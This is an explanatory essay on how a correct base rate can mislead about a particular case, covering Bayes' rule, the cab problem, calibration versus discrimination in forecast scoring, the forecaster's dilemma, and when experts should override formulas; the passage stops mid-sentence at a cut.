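# When a correct base rate misleads about the one case that matters

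## Base rates, calibration and four ways to be misled

A base rate is the share of cases in a given class in which an event happened. Suppose a city's engineers inspect 1,000 bridges and find a serious fault in 20. The base rate of serious faults is 2%, and the 1,000 bridges are the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate it. Doctors, insurers, investors and professional forecasters rely on base rates because what happened in similar cases is often the best available guide to a new one.

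A base rate can also mislead when it is correct. Most new companies never become large and most outbreaks die down, so a person who always predicts these outcomes will be right nearly every time, but will miss the company that becomes a giant and the outbreak that becomes a pandemic. Those few cases may matter more than all the others combined. Arguments about advanced AI often run into the same difficulty when one side counts how past technologies turned out and the other gives reasons why AI may not belong with them. Someone can rely on a correct base rate and be badly wrong about the case that mattered, perhaps without having made a mistake.

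A forecaster is well calibrated if events given probability p happen a share p of the time. For example, it rains on 30% of the days for which a calibrated weather forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain. Calibration is a property of a whole set of forecasts, so a single wet day is little evidence for or against it. Someone who gives every member of a class the base rate will be calibrated as long as the event keeps happening at the same rate, but will not distinguish one case from another. That takes a second skill, discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the cases where the event happens than to those where it does not. Common measures of accuracy, such as the Brier score (the mean squared difference between forecast probability and outcome), reward both skills.

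### The outside view and the inside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the two main styles of forecasting the inside view and the outside view. Kahneman later set out the distinction with Dan Lovallo in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), which argued that decision makers tend strongly to treat each problem as unique, and so neglect the statistics of the past when they judge their current plans. Taking the inside view means forecasting from the details of the case, such as the plan, the obstacles and a model of how things will unfold, while taking the outside view means forecasting from the statistics of a reference class. In the 1993 definition, the outside view also included comparing the case with other members of the class to see where in the range of outcomes it was likely to fall. Later usage has mostly dropped that step. *Inside/Outside View*, a reference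 page on the web forum LessWrong, describes the outside view as ignoring the details of the case, and this narrower sense is the one in which an outside view can go wrong about an exception.

The standard example comes from Kahneman's own experience, and *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints the 1993 account. In 1976 Kahneman was working with a team on a curriculum in judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year he asked each member to write down how long a complete draft would take. The guesses ran from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's expert on curriculum development to recall similar teams at the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up, and that he could recall none of the rest finishing in less than seven years or taking more than ten. He also thought the present team was slightly below average. He had known all this when he wrote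 down a guess as optimistic as everyone else's. The team continued anyway and finished about eight years later.

Kahneman later wrote, in *Beware the 'inside view'*, that the outside view's accuracy in this instance was a fluke and should not count as evidence for the method. He defended the method on general grounds instead, provided that someone chooses the reference class properly. The base rate then supplies what he calls a baseline prediction, the forecast one would make knowing only the category to which a case belongs. Further facts move the forecast away from that baseline. For example, to guess the height of a woman in New York, one should start from the average for the city's women, and guess higher on learning that her son plays centre for his high school basketball team.

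### Bayes' rule and the cab problem

How much higher is a matter of arithmetic. The rule for combining a base rate with evidence about the case is Bayes' rule, and it is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 20% becomes odds of 20 to 80. It reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event has happened or will happen than if not. The posterior odds are the odds one should assign after accounting for the evidence.

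The best-known exercise in the rule is the cab problem, which Kahneman and Tversky introduced in 1972. A cab hits someone at night and drives off. Of the cabs in the city, 85% are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and a court tests him under the same conditions and finds that he names each colour correctly 80% of the time. The task is to find the probability that the cab was Blue. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, multiply prior odds of 15/85 by a likelihood ratio of 80/20. This gives posterior odds of 12/17, or a probability of 12/29 (41%), so the cab is still more likely to have been Green.

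If the two companies' cabs are in accidents in proportion to their fleets, 100 such accidents involve 85 Green cabs and 15 Blue ones. The witness correctly calls 12 of the 15 Blue cabs blue, but also calls 17 of the 85 Green cabs blue. So he reports a blue cab 29 times and is right in 12 of those cases.

The most common answer to the problem is 80%, which is also the median. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, Bar-Hillel (1977) gave a version with the colours swapped to people who were mostly applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, many of them during their entrance exams. Some 36% answered exactly 80%, and only about 10% came close to 41%. It is appealing but wrong to infer from the witness's 80% accuracy that he has an 80% chance of being right this time because, as Bar-Hillel points out, we know he named the rare colour. In the count above, his reports of a blue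 cab are right 41% of the time and his reports of a green cab 96% of the time (68 out of 71). The 80% rate is correct for all his reports taken together, but it misleads about the one report in front of the court.

Professionals make this error too. Tversky and Kahneman describe a 1978 experiment at Harvard Medical School, in which 60 doctors and senior students considered a disease with a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 and a test that wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Almost half said that someone with a positive result had a 95% chance of having the disease. If the test catches every real case, testing 1,000 people yields one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the right answer is about 2%, which eleven people gave.

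### How far the base rate binds

These experiments made "base rate neglect" famous, and for a time the lesson seemed to be that people should pay more attention to base rates. *The base rate fallacy reconsidered* (Koehler, 1996) argued that psychologists had overstated the neglect. Koehler read the experiments as showing that people almost always use base rates to some degree, and use them more when they have learned them from experience, when the problem is stated in frequencies, or when the base rate is more informative than the facts about the case. His deeper objection was to the standard for a correct answer. Few real tasks fit the textbook model unambiguously, and a researcher who applies Bayes' rule without checking its assumptions or asking what the person was trying to achieve has not shown that the person made an error. He added that real base rates are often ambiguous, unreliable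 and unstable.

The first point has good support. In the same issue of the journal, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's *Why do frequency formats improve Bayesian reasoning?* reported on one of the largest studies of such problems. People reached the exact answer by sound reasoning in about half of cases when the problem gave counts instead of percentages. Tversky and Kahneman's own results also show people using base rates. When the cab problem left out the witness, almost everyone answered 15%. In a version where the two companies had equal fleets but Green cabs were responsible for 85% of accidents, the median answer fell from 80% to 60%, apparently because people could now read the number as a sign that Green drivers were reckless.

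That second version of the problem also exposes an assumption in the first, that the two companies' cabs crash equally often. The 15% is Blue's share of cabs on the road, whereas the question is about cabs in accidents. *Implicit assumptions in the Tversky/Kahneman example of the blue and green taxicabs*, a post on a statistics blog, points out that neither version is fully specified. One reader there imagined a Green company so strict with its drivers that it has 85% of the cabs but only 5 to 10% of the accidents. At 10%, the prior odds for Blue become 90/10, the witness multiplies them by four, and the probability that the cab was Blue is about 97%. The original calculation also counts the cabs and applies Bayes' rule correctly, but it relies on equal accident rates. Tversky and Kahneman did say that their answer held "under some reasonable assumptions", and this one is reasonable when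 nothing else is known, but the count of cabs cannot confirm it.

In *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, a commentary on Koehler's article, the philosopher Isaac Levi (1996) argued that Koehler had paid too little attention to the difference between requiring someone to set a probability equal to a base rate and permitting it. Levi also wanted to allow indeterminate probabilities, which are judgments that do not settle on a single number. In the cab problem, a person who knows the make-up of the two fleets may then start from 15%, but a person who doubts that cabs crash in proportion to their numbers may decline to do so, or may hold a range, without committing a fallacy.

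*When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, by the forecaster Ryan Beck, compares two base rates of 5%, one that should weigh heavily in a forecast and one that should weigh less. If 5% of a population has red hair, a person picked at random has a 5% chance of having it, and there is little else to consider. If North Korea tested a long-range missile in 5% of past years (Beck's figure is arbitrary), then 5% is a fair place to start for next year, but a test depends on a political decision rather than a random draw.

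The people who answered 95% to the Harvard question were still wrong, because it told them to assume that they knew nothing about the patient's symptoms. In their commentary *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), Thomsen and Borgida found Koehler's critique persuasive but overstated, and defended the Bayesian standard as still useful. That seems right. Anyone who accepts that a base rate applies to a case and then ignores it is making a mistake, but Bayes' rule does not determine whether the base rate applies.

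### Bad luck, ignored evidence, wrong class, wrong decision

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a family doctor's headache patients has a bleed in the brain (the number is invented for illustration). The doctor knows this rate and sends home a patient who turns out to have had a bleed. The correct base rate may have misled the doctor in any of four ways.

It may have been bad luck, meaning that nothing known beforehand distinguished this case from the others. The patient had an ordinary headache and gave the same answers as hundreds of other patients, but was the one exception in a thousand.

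The doctor may have ignored evidence about the patient, whose headache had come on within seconds and whose neck was stiff. Suppose these signs together are 100 times as common in patients with a bleed as in patients without one. By Bayes' rule, they raise the odds of a bleed from 1:999 to 100:999, a probability of about 9%. A doctor who still thinks the probability is one in a thousand has not multiplied the original odds by 100.

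The doctor may have used the wrong class, either because the case did not relevantly belong to the class that was counted or because conditions had changed since the count. Perhaps the figure of 1 in 1,000 was true of a nearby family practice, but the doctor was covering a shift in an emergency department, where people come only when the pain frightens them and 1 headache in 50 is a bleed.

Or the doctor may have had the right probability but made the wrong decision. In that case, the doctor noticed the signs, correctly put the chance of a bleed at 9%, concluded that the patient was probably fine, and ordered no scan. The conclusion was true, but the doctor should still have ordered the scan, because a scan costs little and a missed bleed can kill.

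Only the last three are mistakes. A doctor who sees 1,000 patients with ordinary headaches should expect about one disaster of the first kind, which no better use of the same information would have prevented. The outcome alone cannot show which of the four occurred, since the patient is equally ill in all of them. To tell, one has to know what information the doctor had at the time, where the count came from and what else the doctor could have done. The answer also depends on what medicine knows at the time. If someone discovers next year that a cheap blood test picks out these patients, missing one will then count as ignoring evidence rather than bad luck.

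A reference class can become the wrong one when conditions change, and this form of the error is the hardest to spot because the class still has the same name. Beck's example is inflation after the COVID-19 pandemic began. A forecaster in early 2020 could have noted that annual inflation had exceeded 5% in 15 of the previous 73 years, or in none of the previous 30, and so put the chance for a coming year somewhere between 0 and 20%. The counts were accurate, but most of those years had seen nothing like a global pandemic. Beck admits that he stuck too closely to base rates and missed the surge. He still advises keeping the base rate when in doubt, since it reflects many influences that a forecaster looking only at the case would overlook.

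Ignoring evidence and choosing the wrong class are not always easy to tell apart. With enough records, the doctor could count bleeds only among patients with a sudden headache and a stiff neck, and the 9% would then also be a base rate, for a narrower class. *Are base rates a natural category of information?* (1996), Connolly's commentary on Koehler's article, raises this doubt more generally. Laboratory problems label one number as the base rate and another as the evidence about the case, but real situations may not divide that way. Gigerenzer faced this difficulty on his way to take an HIV test. He had worked out that, if 2 in 10,000 German men carried the virus, only about 2 of every 52 positive results would be genuine. He then wondered why he should count himself among German men, when he belonged to several other groups with different rates. This is the reference class problem. One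 case belongs to many classes, and the data alone do not determine which to use.

The distinction is still useful because the two errors need different corrections. A doctor who has ignored evidence has sound starting odds and needs to examine the patient more closely, but a doctor who has started from the wrong reference class can still go wrong after a careful examination. In the emergency department, if a sudden headache and stiff neck are as strong evidence of a bleed as they are in the family practice, they turn odds of 1 to 49 into 100 to 49, a probability of 67%. A doctor who weighs the signs perfectly but starts from the family practice's rate arrives at 9%. If the rule is to scan anyone whose risk is above 1%, both figures lead to a scan and the error does no harm. If the rule is to scan only when a bleed is more likely than not, the doctor who used the wrong rate sends home a patient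 with a 67% chance of a bleed.

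## Why a calibrated forecaster can miss every exception

A doctor who tells every headache patient that the chance of a brain bleed is 1 in 1,000 may stay calibrated for a whole career without ever identifying a patient who has one. Only some ways of scoring forecasts would reveal this failure.

The usual measure is the Brier score. With p for the stated probability and o for the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), the formula is:

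Brier score = average of (p − o)²

The best possible score is 0, and a forecaster who was certain and wrong every time would score 1. Someone who believes the probability is q but states p can expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call such a score proper because forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

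### Calibration error, discrimination and uncertainty

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) that the Brier score is made up of three parts. To find them, one groups together all the occasions on which the forecaster stated the same probability. Let f be the share of occasions in a group on which the event happened, and b the base rate across all the groups. Then, averaging over all the forecasts:

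Brier score = average of (p − f)² − average of (f − b)² + b(1 − b)

The first term is calibration error. The middle term is discrimination, which is subtracted because better discrimination lowers the score. The last term is the uncertainty of the class itself, which no forecaster can change.

Someone who always quotes the base rate has only one group, in which p, f and b are equal. Calibration error and discrimination are then both zero, so the score is b(1 − b). For an event with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the score is 0.000999. That is far better than the 0.25 the same method scores on coin tosses, but only because the event is rarer.

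Bröcker proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that every proper score divides in this way, not just the Brier score. The weather scientists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can always repair calibration but cannot improve discrimination. If it rains on 10% of the days when a forecaster announces a 50% chance, listeners can learn to hear "50%" as "10%". But if the forecaster announces the same number every day, no such correction can help listeners tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

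### A volcano with warning signs

Suppose a volcano erupts in 1 year in 1,000. Its lava changes colour in 1 year in 100, and every eruption happens in one of those years (these numbers are invented). A typical 1,000 years then contains 990 years with no colour change, nine with a colour change but no eruption, and one with both. Two volcanologists can make different forecasts and both be perfectly calibrated. One forecasts a 0.1% chance of eruption every year, while the other watches the lava and forecasts 10% in years when it changes colour and 0% in all others.

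The volcanologist who quotes the base rate gets a penalty of 0.001² in each of 999 quiet years and 0.999² in the year of the eruption. The total is 0.999, or 0.000999 a year. The lava watcher gets a penalty of 0.1² in each of nine false alarms and 0.9² in the year of the eruption, for a total of 0.9, or 0.0009 a year. So noticing the only useful evidence on the island and interpreting it perfectly improves the Brier score by only about 10%.

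Simple accuracy is an even worse guide. If the islanders want a yes or no answer, both volcanologists might say yes only when an eruption is more likely than not. They would then say no every year, and be right 99.9% of the time while missing every eruption. Someone who said yes whenever the lava changed colour would catch every eruption but be right only 99.1% of the time.

The logarithmic score, another common measure, gives a very different result. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is now the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and again lower is better. The volcanologist who quotes the base rate scores about 0.0079 a year, and the lava watcher scores about 0.0033, which is 59% lower.

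The two scores disagree because the Brier score depends on differences between probabilities and the logarithmic score on their ratios. Before the eruption, the lava watcher said 10% instead of 0.1%. This lowers the Brier penalty for the year from 0.998 to 0.81, a reduction of 0.188, and the nine false alarms cancel nearly half of it. The logarithmic penalty falls from 6.9 to 2.3 because the lava watcher's probability was 100 times as high. That is a reduction of 4.6, and the false alarms add back only 0.95, slightly less than the volcanologist who quotes 0.1% accumulates over 999 quiet years.

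Neither percentage measures the value of the warning, which depends on how much harm a missed eruption or a false alarm would do. But when events are very rare, the best forecasters and useless ones are likely to get similar Brier scores. With the logarithmic score, a single forecast of 0 for something that then happens makes the average infinite. The lava watcher can safely forecast 0 only because, in this example, signs always appear before an eruption.

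If the volcanologist gives a 0.1% chance of eruption in a year when the lava has changed colour, she is ignoring evidence, which is one of the four ways of being misled. On a volcano that gave no warning, the same forecast would be the best available and the eruption would be bad luck. The score is 0.000999 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart unless another forecaster did better.

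### Experts and rocks

The island comes from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022). Alexander describes a security guard who assumes that every noise is the wind, a doctor who tells every patient that their symptoms are nothing serious, and a futurist who says that no invention will change much. Each is right 99.9% of the time, and a rock with the prediction written on it could replace any of them. On the island, a queen consults honest volcanologists and a secret cult whose members always say that the volcano is not erupting. She punishes false alarms and promotes advisers who were confident and right. After five hundred years, all her advisers belong to the cult, and the volcano erupts.

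In the example, a volcanologist who works for 40 years has a 33% chance of seeing the lava change colour at least once, and nine in ten such alarms are false. The chance of an eruption in those 40 years is only 4%. A ruler who judges people by how their warnings turned out will therefore penalise many honest volcanologists and hardly ever catch a cultist.

Using a proper scoring rule does not solve the problem quickly. A given century has about a 90% chance of passing without an eruption. In a quiet century with one year of signs, the lava watcher's Brier score is 0.0001, the score for always quoting 0.1% is 0.000001, and the cult's score is a perfect 0. The logarithmic score ranks them in the same order. Both scores eventually favour the lava watcher, but this takes longer than most institutions last.

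Alexander also worries about false consensus. Someone who is 99.9% sure that nothing will happen may consult several experts, hear them all agree, and end up 99.999% sure. By Bayes' rule, that increase is justified only if the experts' agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 100. If the experts would have said the same thing whatever the lava looked like, the ratio is 1 and the probability should not change.

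The writer Zvi Mowshowitz answered the essay case by case in *Rock is Strong*. One of his objections is that the futurist cannot be the best forecaster if someone is keeping score, because the first big change will make the futurist's Brier score "explode". The logarithmic score does explode for a futurist who says 0%, but the Brier penalty for one forecast can never exceed 1. On the island, always saying 0% scores 0.001 over the full thousand years, against 0.000999 for the base rate and 0.0009 for the lava watcher. The objection is stronger when exceptions are more common. If one in ten predicted changes happens, the futurist will make a heavily penalized mistake within a few years rather than a few centuries.

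Mowshowitz also doubts that many rules are right 99.9% of the time. Alexander's professional sceptic dismisses every strange-sounding idea and is wrong about one drug for COVID-19. Mowshowitz reckons that to be right 99.9% of the time despite that mistake, the sceptic would need to have written a thousand columns, or two a week for ten years. A rule that perpetual motion machines do not work is never wrong, but a rule that ridiculous-sounding ideas are wrong depends on what someone counts as ridiculous, and it might be right only 90% of the time about untested treatments. The percentage also depends on how one divides up the cases. A former lifeguard commented under the post that, by a rough count, someone was drowning on about 1 in 100,000 of the glances that lifeguards took at the pool, so a lifeguard who was right on 99.9% of glances could still miss every drowning.

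He replies mainly that the queen is at fault, because she asked for warnings and then punished people for giving them. He thinks she should judge a warning by whether the evidence justified it, not by whether the volcano erupted. He also suggests that she divide the institute into three departments that do not talk to one another, and have someone secretly leave strange-smelling material near the volcano to see who reports it. He wants her to work out how often alarms should go off, and to grow suspicious if they stop.

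This is good advice, and the planted evidence is the best part, because it tests discrimination without waiting for an eruption. Counting alarms is much slower. If the lava changes colour once a century on average, an honest institute has a 37% chance of going a hundred years without raising an alarm, and about a 5% chance of going three hundred. If the institute also made many other predictions, as Mowshowitz suggests, the queen could check some of them in her own lifetime.

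He adds that some warnings are worse than none. In another of Alexander's stories, a weatherman in a port never predicts a hurricane and grows famous until one strikes. Mowshowitz guesses that the town's other forecasters, whose warnings kept ships in harbour, may have been no better than chance. If so, the weatherman helped the town by ignoring them. Alexander's conclusion depends on whether the signs in such cases carry any information, which the essay does not settle. There is some evidence that experts can fail to beat a very simple rule. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told the podcast Freakonomics that political experts in his long study mostly did slightly worse than a rule that extrapolated from the present.

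### Judging forecasters only by disasters

After an eruption, the islanders may go to the other extreme and judge forecasters only by whether they predicted it. The table gives Brier scores for four forecasters of the imaginary volcano, judged in three ways.

| Forecast | All 1,000 years | A quiet century with one year of signs | Eruption years only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 0.001 | 0 | 1 |
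| Always 0.1% | 0.000999 | 0.000001 | 0.998 |
| 10% with signs, otherwise 0% | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 0.81 |
| Always 100% | 0.999 | 1 | 0 |

Judged on eruption years alone, the forecaster who predicts an eruption every single year is perfect.

In *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues argue that the public often judges real forecasters this way. After the 2007–08 financial crisis, for instance, people credited the economists who had predicted it with superior ability. After a 2009 earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, a court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison. The scientists were acquitted only in 2015.

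To show how the problem arises, Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part a forecaster could know and a larger part that was pure chance. The "perfect" forecaster knew the first part and predicted it. The "unconditional" forecaster always predicted the overall average, which here amounts to quoting a base rate. The "extremist" knew as much as the perfect forecaster but added 2.5 to every prediction, although only one outcome in 20 exceeded 1.64. Across all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the perfect forecaster, 0.99 for the unconditional one and 6.96 for the extremist. Among the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did best, with an error of 1.61, compared with 2.12 for the perfect forecaster and 4.30 for the unconditional one.

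Most very large outcomes are large partly because of chance, which nobody could have predicted. When the outcome in this simulation is 2, the perfect forecast averages only about 0.67. Anyone who checks only the extreme cases will therefore find that even the best possible forecasts were too low. The effect shrinks as the predictable part of the outcome grows, and when that part is large enough, the perfect forecaster wins on the extreme cases too. The danger is therefore greatest in fields where prediction is hard, and Lerch and colleagues suggest economics and earthquakes as examples.

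It also appears in real data. The same researchers compared four statistical models that forecast American economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. One of them, which allowed its parameters to change over time, beat a simple baseline model on every measure across all quarters, but lost to it on every measure across the most extreme tenth or so, which had very low growth or high inflation. For those extreme quarters, all four models also seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which is hardly believable.

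Reviewing forecasts only for cases with a certain outcome is misleading even when nobody is looking for someone to blame. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and asks whether its forecast was any good. If the shop reviews only such days, its forecasts will seem too low even if they are calibrated, and whoever makes them will learn to forecast too high.

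### People who called the extreme event

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang looked for the same pattern among human forecasters. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) combines a formal model, two laboratory experiments and data from a *Wall Street Journal* survey of economists. In the model, everyone receives noisy signals and some people overreact to them. Extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts one. People who overreact predict extreme outcomes often, so they make up a large share of those who predict one correctly.

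The field data came from seven consecutive surveys, in which about 50 economists forecast figures such as inflation every six months. An outcome counted as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average prediction. Economists who called more of these outcomes correctly had larger errors overall, with a correlation of 0.53. *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that the analyst with the most correct extreme calls, six, had the worst overall record, missing by 41.5% on average, against 17.4% for the others. Denrell also describes Sung Won Sohn, who came closest in the last survey by predicting high inflation when most others did not. Sohn credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker who could not keep up with demand for jeans at $250 a pair. In the two previous surveys he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

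Denrell's conclusion that successful bold predictions do not signal competence "at all" is too strong. Three years of surveys contain few separate surprises, since a jump in inflation surprises nearly everyone at once, and economists who happened to lean the right way would have shared the same few hits. A hit is weak evidence of skill when many people raise alarms constantly, but strong evidence when the person who scored it rarely does. On the imaginary island, for example, a forecaster who said 10% just before the eruption and 0 in almost every other year would deserve a great deal of credit.

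The economist Steven Levitt said on Freakonomics that his mother predicted a stock market crash every year. She was right twice in 15 years and talked a lot about those two. By Murphy's measure she had no discrimination, because she made the same prediction every year, as the volcano cult did. A forecast of 13% every year would have been calibrated but less memorable.

Overreaction may not be the whole explanation either, because the economists may have had an incentive to be bold. Denrell chose the survey partly because he thought they had none. But Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, studied the same newspaper's panel and noted recent work suggesting that professionals may gain by making more extreme forecasts than accuracy alone would justify. A theoretical paper by Lichtendahl and Winkler, which LeCompte summarises, finds that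 competing forecasters can rationally state extreme probabilities. Someone who wants to finish first of 50 needs to be right when the others are wrong. If the economists were competing in this way, their bold calls were still poor guides to the future, but the remedy would be to change the prize rather than to find economists with better judgment.

### Scoring every case

Lerch and colleagues conclude that arguably the only remedy is to score every forecast, including those nobody would otherwise have asked about. This works against Levitt's mother at once, and against the cult once there are enough eruptions to count. The scoring rule should be proper and chosen in advance, and the reward should depend on the score itself rather than on coming first. The queen can also safely group cases by forecast, but not by outcome. She can take all the years in which someone said 10% and check whether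 about a tenth of them had eruptions, but she cannot fairly judge forecasters by taking only the years with eruptions and checking who gave the highest number.

Asking for probabilities rather than single figures also helps. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that the errors in a large set of experts' single-figure forecasts appear to be very heavy-tailed, meaning that a few enormous misses make up much of the total. The average of such errors may never stabilize, however many forecasts one collects. The Brier score avoids this problem because the penalty for any single miss is at most 1. That same limit makes the score so insensitive on the island.

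Statisticians have also devised proper scores that give extra weight to the extreme range without discarding the other cases. In the simulation, these scores again ranked the perfect forecaster first and the extremist last. But Lerch and colleagues found that they did little to help tell good forecasts from bad ones. They also found the scores seriously flawed when the extreme range contained few or no observations, because the better score then went to whoever had given extreme events the lower probability, as the cult had in the quiet centuries.

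The queen has too few eruptions on record to tell the lava watchers from the cult. If she could pool records from 200 similar volcanoes over 50 years, she would have 10,000 years of forecasts and could expect about ten eruptions, enough to start telling the two groups apart. She would first have to decide which volcanoes were similar to hers.

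## How much evidence about the case should move a forecast off the base rate

If a man goes to the cinema every week, a friend should predict that he will very probably go this week, unless he has just broken his leg. The psychologist Paul Meehl used this example in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, and "broken leg" has become the usual name for a fact about one case that rightly overrides the statistics.

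Bayes' rule shows why a broken leg is enough to move the forecast far from the man's base rate. Suppose he goes to the cinema in nine weeks out of ten, and a freshly broken leg is 1,000 times as common among people who stay at home as among people who go. Both numbers are invented, but the second is large because very few people go to see a film on the day they break a leg. The odds that he goes fall from 9:1 to 9:1,000, a probability of less than 1%.

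People arguing for an exception usually have a harder task, because they want to show that a rare event is likely. If the base rate is 1 in 1,000, the prior odds are 1:999. A sign that is 20 times as common before the event as at other times raises the odds to 20:999, a probability of about 2%. Its likelihood ratio of 20 is strong compared with the witness's 4 in the cab problem, but the event remains very unlikely. Reaching 10% takes a ratio of 111, and reaching 50% takes 999.

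Suppose 100 out of 100,000 cases end in the event. A sign appears in 80 of those 100 cases and in 4% of the other 99,900, which is 3,996 cases. Then only 80 of the 4,076 cases with the sign, or about 2%, end in the event. For the sign to make the event at least as likely as not, it could appear in no more than 80 of the 99,900 other cases, making it about as rare among them as the event is overall.

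Several weaker signs can move a forecast as far as one strong sign. If the base rate is 1 in 1,000, three independent signs with a likelihood ratio of 10 each have a combined ratio of 1,000, which raises the probability to about 50%. Signs are independent if, among cases with the same outcome, one does not make the others more likely. Three news stories repeating the same rumour count as one sign and raise the probability to only about 1%.

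### Experts who overrule a formula

Meehl's book was mainly about whether experts predict better than formulas. Clinical prediction means an expert weighs the facts of a case in their head, and statistical prediction means a formula or table combines them. Meehl found about 20 comparisons, and the statistical method was at least as good in every one. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 such studies. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%.

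Many of the studies were therefore close to ties. Meehl's summary was harsher on clinicians: in a 1996 preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he wrote that no more than 5% of the 136 studies favoured the clinician. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), a separate review of 67 studies of mental health practitioners, found only "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods.

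The broken-leg idea is that an expert should see the formula's answer and change it when there is good reason, so a contest between an expert and a formula does not quite test it. In the journal *Science* in 1989, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl discussed experts who can see a formula's answer and overrule it. In one study they described, clinicians diagnosed progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. A formula classified 83% of new cases correctly, compared with 63% for inexperienced clinicians and 58% for experienced ones. When the clinicians also saw the formula's answers, the inexperienced group's score rose to 68% and the experienced group's to 75%, so both groups would have done better by copying the formula every time.

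Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions. They thought clinicians might gain an advantage by overriding it less often, but said nobody had tested this properly.

Overriding a formula can easily reduce accuracy. Suppose a formula gives the right yes-or-no answer in 800 of 1,000 cases (again, invented numbers). An expert who overrides 100 answers at random will correct about 20 errors and introduce about 80, so accuracy falls from 80% to 74%. To break even, the expert has to be right in half of the overrides, which requires evidence of an error with a likelihood ratio of 4. If the formula is right 95% of the time, the ratio has to be 19, so overriding a more accurate formula requires stronger evidence.

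In a large modern test, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a big American city who saw an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant and could ignore it. Misconduct meant failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime. A judge who releases few defendants will see little misconduct whatever her skill, so the economists compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done, so the economists estimated it from the records of other judges, which was possible because cases are assigned to judges almost at random.

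On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

Results from other fields are mostly similar. *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent et al., 2022) discusses a tool for assessing young offenders that lets clinicians change a risk category in exceptional cases, and cites studies in which these changes made the tool less predictive. Angelova and her colleagues cite research showing that hiring managers who often overrode a test made worse hires, and that most departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification.

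This evidence is about overriding formulas that already used several facts about each case, whereas a base rate uses none. A doctor is probably wrong to ignore a good diagnostic formula, but it is certainly a mistake to quote the overall rate of brain bleeds to a patient with a stiff neck. The outcomes in these studies were also fairly common. In the bail study, around one in six released defendants committed misconduct, so a judge would see many examples. Someone forecasting an event with a base rate of 1 in 1,000 may never see one, and will have little chance to learn which signs predict it.

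### Why people see too many broken legs

Almost every case has something unusual about it. An expert reading one file notices the odd detail but does not see the hundreds of other files that had equally odd details and ended in the ordinary way. The likelihood ratio depends on those other cases. A vivid detail also makes it easy to imagine how the exception would happen, but that does not show how often it happens.

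The bail study reports suggestive evidence of this. The less skilled judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an address in another state, and too little to some that predicted more. They also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in results.

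Poor feedback probably makes the habit harder to break. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so a judge never learns that a detention was needless, but may learn from the news that releasing someone against the algorithm's advice was a mistake.

The more skilled judges seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. They were not simply more cautious, since they overrode the algorithm about as often as the less skilled judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. In a survey, the more skilled judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the less skilled judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The two groups had a similar number of years of experience.

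Overrides are therefore most likely to help when the expert knows something relevant that the formula leaves out. Consistent with this, one study that Angelova and colleagues cite found that doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less than other patients did, perhaps because they knew more. An expert should not count a fact again because it looks striking in the file if the formula already includes it. An organisation can find out which of its experts override the formula well by recording its forecast next to theirs and scoring both, as long as it can learn how the cases turned out.

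### When the evidence is an argument

It is obvious without any theory why a broken leg keeps a man at home. But people often expect an exception because of a mechanism, a causal account of why this case should turn out differently from the rest of its class. An engineer might argue that a new type of dam will fail in a way that older dams could not, and some arguments about advanced AI have the same form. The event may be likely if the mechanism is real, but otherwise the base rate still applies.

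Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this kind of uncertainty. They were worried about the opposite situation, in which scientists calculate that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Such a calculation gives the probability only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is:

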